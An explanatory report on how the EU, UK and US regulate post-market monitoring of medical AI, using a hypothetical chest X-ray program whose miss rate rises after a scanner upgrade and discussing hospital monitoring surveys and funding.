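The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. Each manufacturer must have a written surveillance plan, with indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. These thresholds can serve as an operating boundary by setting a maximum error rate. However, the manufacturer chooses them and could set one so loose that a failing device would never cross it.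 For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must also write safety reports, at least once a year for the two highest-risk classes and at least every two years for the class below.

A manufacturer must report any serious incident, including one that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The manufacturer usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

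The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. No general American rule requires this. Member states must encourage hospitals to report serious incidents, but national law determines whether hospitals have to. Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall dangerous devices, and national authorities can order them to if they don't.

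The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that device before sale. For high-risk AI, Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The manufacturer can build this monitoring into its existing surveillance system. It still reports harm to patients under the device rules, and reports breaches of fundamental rights separately under the AI Act.

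Two other parts of the act matter more for monitoring. High-risk systems must automatically log events that help to identify risks. Khan and Saeed recommend that a medical log include the model version, inputs, outputs and any time a clinician overrode the program. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. That is much longer than the 30 days after which the FAMOS platform deleted its raw data, but a missed tumour may take more than a year to be discovered, so a suitable period for an X-ray program would have to be several years.

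Hospitals must also monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither US federal device law nor the British surveillance rules impose an equivalent requirement on hospitals.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as prioritising emergency calls. For AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. An X-ray program that a hospital bought in 2026 could therefore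 run for years without being subject to Article 72.

The duties may also shrink. Khan and Saeed note that the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equal protection. Article 72 is an obvious candidate for such limits because it overlaps heavily with the device regulation's surveillance rules. Losing the logging rules or the hospital's duty to suspend use would matter more, because the device regulation has no close equivalent to either.

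### United Kingdom: stricter surveillance since 2025

New surveillance regulations took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland continues to follow the EU's device regulation. The British rules cover devices in general, including software, and closely resemble the European ones. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, review the data they collect, and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15, 10 or two days, depending on the incident. They must also report significant upward trends in other incidents.

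Most of these duties fall on the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report a faulty device through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 also requires organisations that introduce health software to keep a record of its hazards and manage them while it is in use. The manufacturer can recall a device, and the authorities can suspend its supply for up to six months to protect health or safety. As elsewhere, a hospital can stop using a program without waiting for the manufacturer or the authorities to act.

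The 2025 regulations don't specifically address drift or retraining. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare, but its recommendations create no duties until the government turns them into rules. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the United States were all moving oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use during 2026. He says this brings companies conditional authorisation and more monitoring duties. He thinks it could benefit both patients and developers, but only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

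### One scanner upgrade under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital uses a new program that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. (This assumes that all three jurisdictions allow it, which the UK currently does not.) The program clears 1,000 films a month. Its validation study predicted that 0.25% of them would contain a significant missed finding. Radiologists read a random 10% of the cleared films as an audit.

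On 1 March, the hospital upgrades the software on its X-ray machines. The images look slightly smoother, and the program's miss rate rises to 1%. By the end of May, it has missed findings on about 30 of 3,000 cleared films, instead of the expected seven or eight.

| What the hospital learns | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April: the program is flagging fewer films than usual | No report due | The hospital tells the manufacturer, and suspends the program if it suspects a risk | No report due |
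| 1 June: the audit finds three misses, one of them a lung mass, and the hospital tells the manufacturer | Manufacturer reports by 1 July if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury | Manufacturer reports by 16 June if a miss might have led to serious harm | Same as in the EU |
| 1 September: the hospital links a patient's death to a fourth miss and tells the manufacturer | Hospital reports within 10 working days, manufacturer by 1 October | Manufacturer reports by 11 September | Same as in the EU |

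The April alarm comes a month and a half before the audit result. At that point, only EU law requires anything of the hospital, and even there the hospital must judge whether the drop in flagged films is a risk.

In June, the manufacturer might argue that nothing has malfunctioned, because it never promised to catch every finding and a single miss is consistent with a 0.25% miss rate. Three misses in 300 films are harder to explain, because at the old rate an audit of that size would find three or more only about 4% of the time. That narrowly meets the usual 5% standard for a statistically significant increase, which would matter under the European and British trend rules if the misses were too minor to report individually.

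But the audit's result depended partly on luck. With a true miss rate of 1%, a sample of 300 films contains three or more misses only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the quadrupled miss rate would not have produced a statistically significant result. The reliability of a legal trigger based on statistical significance therefore depends on the sample, and neither the European nor the British rules specify how many films must be read.

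Reporting the fault also doesn't identify the patients who were missed. About 27 of the 30 misses are among the 2,700 films that nobody audited, which include the film of the patient who died. Reading all of them would take about 142 hours at the 189 seconds per film reported in one trial. A hospital that had done this in June might have found the fourth tumour in time.

The rules for repairing a system also differ. In the United States, a manufacturer whose change control plan covers new scanner software could retrain the program, run the agreed tests and release it. Without such a plan, it would probably need a new application. In Europe and Britain, an independent certification body normally has to review a significant change. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider specified the changes in advance. The FDA, the MHRA and Canada's regulator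 published shared, non-binding principles for change control plans in 2023.

### What adverse-event reports miss

The three June misses would reach a regulator only because the hospital ran an audit. Adverse-event reports reveal faults that people notice, such as a glucose reading that doesn't match a patient's symptoms, much better than they reveal a small rise in missed tumours.

Even a complete set of reports wouldn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include the number of films the program processed. Ten reports could come from 1,000 films or from a million. The person reporting could also mistakenly blame the scanner instead of the program.

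Planned studies can find problems that reports miss. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of a program that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The program's AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use at several hospitals. A drop this large can happen without any dramatic failure. The investigators found it because they had planned to compare the program's outputs with patients' diagnoses.

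### How many hospitals monitor

In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey and found that 58.1% of hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them in 2024. This is the most widely quoted figure for American hospitals. Conteh and colleagues cite it as evidence of a systemic failure, writing that "only 58.1%" of hospitals monitored at all.

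That reading of the number is slightly inaccurate. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published a fuller breakdown of the same survey, covering hospitals that used predictive AI in their electronic records.

| Does the hospital monitor its models after introducing them? | Share of hospitals, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Yes, all or most of them | 58% |
| Yes, some or a few | 20% |
| Don't know | 18% |
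| No | about 3% (the remainder) |

Nearly four in five hospitals reported at least some monitoring, and very few said they did none. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the respondent was usually the chief information officer, who should know which programs the hospital checks. But only 41% of hospitals named their IT staff as responsible for evaluating AI, so the survey may sometimes have gone to the wrong person.

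Both figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% responded in 2024, although both analyses adjusted for differences such as size. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked what proportion of models a hospital had evaluated on its own data, so a hospital that checked each model once could give the same answer as one that checks every week. Conteh and colleagues add that most hospitals that monitored their models lacked continuous drift detection, but a question about proportions can't establish this.

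The survey also covers a different kind of product from autonomous medical systems. The models predict events such as falls or missed appointments, and staff usually decide how to act on the predictions. The survey didn't cover insulin pumps, implants or programs that report X-rays. It is reasonable evidence of how well hospitals are prepared to monitor AI, but it doesn't measure how many monitor an autonomous medical system.

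Splitting responsibility among several groups may be part of the problem. Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more errors than one, but each can assume that another is watching. Before hospitals introduce a device, Schabacker wants them to decide who can override it, who can suspend it across a unit and who can declare it safe to use again.

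### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

There are good reasons to make manufacturers monitor their devices: they earn money from them, understand how they work and can compare results from many hospitals. But manufacturers also have an interest in finding few problems, and they usually lack the later scans and diagnoses that would show what the device missed. In the scanner example, the manufacturer might not know about the upgrade.

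A manufacturer may not fully control its own product. Khan and Saeed point out that a company that builds a medical program on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties, but the supplier can retrain the model and change how the program behaves. The AI Act requires the supplier to provide information, but a small company may struggle to get it from a large foreign supplier. Khan and Saeed recommend requiring this information in the purchase contract.

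Hospitals know their own scanners and have the patients' records, but many lack money and staff. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm, the typical hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on overseeing AI. The figure was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals, according to Advisory Board (2025). Four in five respondents said it was hard to verify vendors' claims without a formal oversight system.

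Small hospitals also have a statistical disadvantage. An audit of 600 films that finds no misses is enough to support a miss rate below 0.5%. A hospital whose program clears 1,000 films a month can complete that audit in six months by sampling 10% of them. At a hospital whose program clears 100 a month, radiologists would have to read every cleared film for six months, so the program would save them no reading time during the audit.

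Outside bodies could pool small hospitals' results and would have less reason than the hospitals to hide bad ones. ECRI's project may develop into something like this. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026 that covers monitoring as one of its five areas, according to HIT Consultant (2026). But certification can only establish that a hospital has a process for monitoring, and someone still has to read the films.

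Conteh and colleagues propose dividing the work by law, with a national registry of healthcare AI, compulsory oversight committees in hospitals, and performance guarantees and outside certification for developers. They rightly identify money and expertise as a constraint on everything else. But their evidence comes from 22 mostly observational or qualitative studies, and nobody has tested the combined scheme.

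A hospital that builds its own AI acts as both manufacturer and user. In ONC's survey, half of the hospitals using predictive AI had some models they had developed themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants neither to regulate them as commercial devices nor to leave them unregulated. A hospital that develops its own model has the best access to outcomes, but it would also be evaluating a model it built.

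For commercial devices, the most sensible arrangement is probably for the manufacturer to pay, the hospital to supply the films and reference answers, and an outside body to choose the sample and publish the result. Manufacturers would pass much of the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, but a small hospital wouldn't have to find money for monitoring after buying the program. A hospital would still need someone on site who can switch the program off on the day of a bad scanner upgrade, because even the strictest of the three reporting systems normally allows the manufacturer days to respond.
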